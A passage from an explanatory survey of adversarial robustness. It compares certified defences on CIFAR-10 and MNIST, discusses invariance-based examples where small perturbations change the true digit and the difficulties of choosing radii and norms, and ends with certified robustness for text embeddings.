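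Smoothing also leads on CIFAR-10. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and then adapted to denoised images, Carlini and colleagues reached 63.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. LipNeXt reaches 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42, even with synthetic training images. Its clean accuracy is higher, though (92.7% versus 85.9%).

Brau and colleagues count the probabilistic guarantee as a drawback of smoothing, because more confidence takes more computation. With 100,000 unanimous votes, however, cutting the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The number of passes through the network is a much bigger disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even a prediction takes hundreds to thousands of passes, which rules out real-time use. LipNeXt computes both the label and the certificate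 in one pass.

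## Handwritten digits at large radii: when the ball is wrong

A clear ball is desirable only if every point in it has the same true label as its centre. This holds for most photographs at 8/255, though people relabelled a few in the CIFAR-10 study. MNIST is a harder test because some MNIST networks withstand easily visible ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

At a radius of 0.5, no classifier can be robust on more than one class. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle value, so the uniformly grey image is in every ball. A classifier gives that image one label, so it can be right throughout the balls of only one class, which limits robust accuracy on MNIST to about 11%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends using this limit to check published defences, because the attack must have been faulty if a network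 seems to do better than guessing at 0.5.

Yang and colleagues report that the closest two MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so the balls around these images already overlap at a radius of 0.4. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) calculates a minimum error for any classifier on a sample of MNIST images, and this minimum rises with the radius.

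At a radius of 0.3, no two training balls with different labels overlap, so some classifier is right throughout all of them by the usual definition. But the balls also contain images that are not in MNIST, and a person may read some of these as other digits.

### Changing the digit inside the ball

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues searched for such images in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The same five researchers extended the experiment in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020).

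Their automatic method uses no classifier. It takes a test digit and looks for a similar training image of another digit, which it may rotate, shift, shear or resize. It then changes each pixel value in the test digit by at most ε to bring it closer to that image. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the same limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unmodified. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on the same new digit. This never happened with unmodified images. At a radius of 0.3, the automatic method changed the label of 21% of images and editing by hand changed 26%. At 0.4, the automatic method changed 37% and editing by hand changed 88%. The gap at 0.4 shows that the automatic method misses many possible changes, so its rates are lower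 bounds.

The next table compares three networks. The first two columns of figures give accuracy under ordinary attacks, measured against the original labels. The last two give the share of relabelled images on which the network's prediction matched the label people gave.

| Network | Attack at 0.3 | Attack at 0.4 | Agreement at 0.3 | Agreement at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
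| PGD training at 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

Binary-ABS rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. This makes it robust, because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and a change of 0.4 rarely pushes one past the midpoint. But if someone adds strokes of brightness 0.4 that turn a 1 into what a person sees as a 4, rounding deletes those strokes and leaves the 1.

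The figures at 0.3 come from only about 20 relabelled images. In the 2019 experiment the ordinary network also failed to agree with people on any of them, so the comparison at that radius is weak. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence from a series of networks with the same architecture, trained at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with people on the relabelled images. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the ordinarily trained network did.

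They also tested a network with a proof of at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A network that always kept the original label would agree with people about as often, because people had relabelled 37% of the first set and 88% of the second. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on images that now show a different digit.

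### Too much and too little sensitivity

For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people see another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people give } x+\delta \text{ a different label}\}.$$

If a network is robust at x with a radius above ε*(x), it must mislabel at least one image that people can read. With a smaller radius, its prediction may still change in response to larger changes that people consider irrelevant. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate both problems with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A network whose prediction is constant within that distance must give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch, but a smaller ball doesn't cover the noise.

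A better measure of distance would remove the conflict, but finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images. If any two images of the same class were closer together than any two images of different classes, one stored example per class would be enough to label every image correctly, by choosing the nearest. Distances in ℓ∞ are far from this ideal. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports that copying the label of the nearest training image is right for only 21.08% of MNIST test images. A single pixel that is black in one image and white in another puts them at distance 1, even if both show the same digit.

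Tramèr and colleagues give an example of how a network can ignore meaningful changes and still be accurate. The first coordinate of each input, +½ or −½, determines the true label. The second coordinate, +1 or −1, nearly always has the same sign as the first in the training and test data, but not in the wider world. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate is accurate on these data and stable up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.99. Yet a change of slightly more than ½ to the first coordinate reverses the true label without affecting the classifier.

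MNIST has features of this kind because its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and withstands changes of 0.4, but it is a poor definition of an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues added rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but still less often than an ordinary network did.

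Training on relabelled images is another possible remedy. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried it with 500 images that ten people had labelled. They tested agreement on 100 images that Tramèr and colleagues had provided:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD attack at 0.3 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
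| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial and relabelled images together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Combined training lowered ordinary robustness by about 10 points and raised agreement by 13, so the trade-off remained. The labels had to come from people. When Rauter and colleagues instead gave each altered image the label of the image the automatic method started from, retraining the ordinary network reduced its clean accuracy to 7.9%.

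### Choosing a radius

A single radius cannot suit every image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, and a 1 makes a more convincing 7 or 4 than most other digits. The ideal radius for each image is ε*(x), but measuring it takes human judgements. Methods such as MMA give each training image its own radius, but they base it on the network's current decision boundary, which doesn't show where people would change the label.

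Class separation isn't a safe guide either, though it is easy to measure. On MNIST, half the separation is 0.37, but people relabelled about a fifth of the automatically altered images at 0.3, so a person may see a different digit well before balls from different classes touch. On CIFAR-10, half the separation is 27/255, and Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people.

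In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) tested whether half the separation is a good radius for training. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with uniform random noise up to a chosen ℓ∞ radius. Clean accuracy was 91.7% without noise, 91.9% with noise of up to 0.01 and 86.1% with noise of up to 0.106, which is half the separation. The gain at 0.01 is too small to be statistically reliable, but the loss at 0.106 is clear. On a two-dimensional dataset, the best training radius was almost twice half the separation, so half the separation was not the best radius on either dataset. These results are for random noise, and the best radius for adversarial training could be different.

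### Choosing a norm

A network can be robust in one norm but not in another. The PGD network in the first table withstood 92% of ℓ∞ attacks at 0.3, but its accuracy was 0% when an attacker could change any 25 pixels by any amount. A network trained against ℓ2 changes of length 2 had 40% accuracy under the 25-pixel attack and 1% under the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3.

The shapes of the balls explain much of this. Turning 25 pixels from black to white moves an image an ℓ∞ distance of 1, far outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. Conversely, the largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 2 around a 784-pixel image has a radius of only 2/28, or about 0.07.

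Proofs have the same problem. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) reports that networks trained to be provably robust in ℓ∞ had almost no certified accuracy in ℓ2, although ℓ2 attacks failed on many images. These networks may be more robust in ℓ2 than the proofs show.

Requiring robustness in several norms at once closes some of these gaps, but it also adds images whose true label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues made a version of their automatic method that changes as few pixels as possible. It altered about 25 pixels per image, and people gave 55% of the resulting images a different label.

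### Attackers outside the ball

A different objection is that real attackers have no reason to stay inside a small ball. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system where attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, a spammer can design an image from scratch, and someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

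One attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues left the digit and the pixels within two steps of it alone but could change the rest of the background freely. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read every digit. A ball large enough to contain these changes would also contain images of other digits, so a larger radius cannot solve the problem.

Gilmer and colleagues also point out that an attacker can wait for an unmodified image that the network gets wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with judging security by the number of errors alone, because how easily an attacker can find and repeat them also matters.

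Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness in a small ball doesn't imply robustness against realistic attackers. But they argue that a network that fails in the ball will almost certainly fail against those attackers too, since an attacker with more freedom can usually still make the small change. They also give two reasons to study small changes even without an attacker: to find the worst case among rare natural disturbances, and to compare machine perception with human perception. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the public ranking, also calls robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient.

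This reply holds only if every change in the ball is harmless. At a radius of 8/255 that is nearly true, so a failure there is a real weakness. On MNIST at 0.4, a network also counts as failing when it correctly classifies an image that has been changed into a different digit, so low robust accuracy would not be evidence that the network is insecure.

### Text has no agreed distance

People can agree that a small enough pixel change to a photograph is harmless. Text has no equivalent, because it consists of separate words or word pieces, called tokens, with nothing halfway between two of them. Counting changed words doesn't help much, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it.

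A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Embeddings are points in a continuous space, so we can draw a ball around them, search it with gradients and compute certified radii, as with images. The results describe how the model responds to nearby lists of numbers, most of which don't correspond to any text.

Suppose the embeddings of any two different tokens are at least 1 apart. If each embedding in a sentence can move by at most 0.5, the original sentence is the only one in the allowed region. A proof of robustness there is valid, but it covers no rewording. An error at a point between tokens also doesn't show that any real sentence causes the same error. Training for stability in such a region might still improve a model's behaviour on real text, but only tests on real text can establish that.

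The radius also depends on the arbitrary scale of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights that the model first applies to them leaves its output for every text unchanged but doubles all distances in embedding space. A radius of 0.5 in one model is therefore not directly comparable to 0.5 in another.

Some models produce a single embedding for a whole text, and these can serve as a measure of similarity in meaning. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study the case where one model measures similarity and another assigns the label. They approximate small changes in wording by a continuous variable u. To leading order, a change u has squared length uᵀBu in the first model's space and uᵀAu in the second's, where the matrices A and B depend on the text. The largest ratio between the two is

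$$\lambda^* = \max_{u \ne 0} \frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u}.$$

A rewording within distance η in the first space can move the text by at most about η√λ* in the second. With η = 0.1 and λ* = 9, that is 0.3. If the classifier's boundary is farther than this from the original text in the second space, the label should not change under this approximation. The factor √λ* is a local Lipschitz constant from one space to the other, so this is the same kind of certificate as for images.

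Its value for text depends on the first model, because texts within η may differ in meaning and some faithful paraphrases may lie farther away. The continuous variable also only approximates a set of separate sentences. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore also consider searches over a finite list of paraphrases. One paraphrase that changes the label shows that the classifier is not robust, but finding none is strong evidence of robustness only if the list covers the neighbourhood densely enough.
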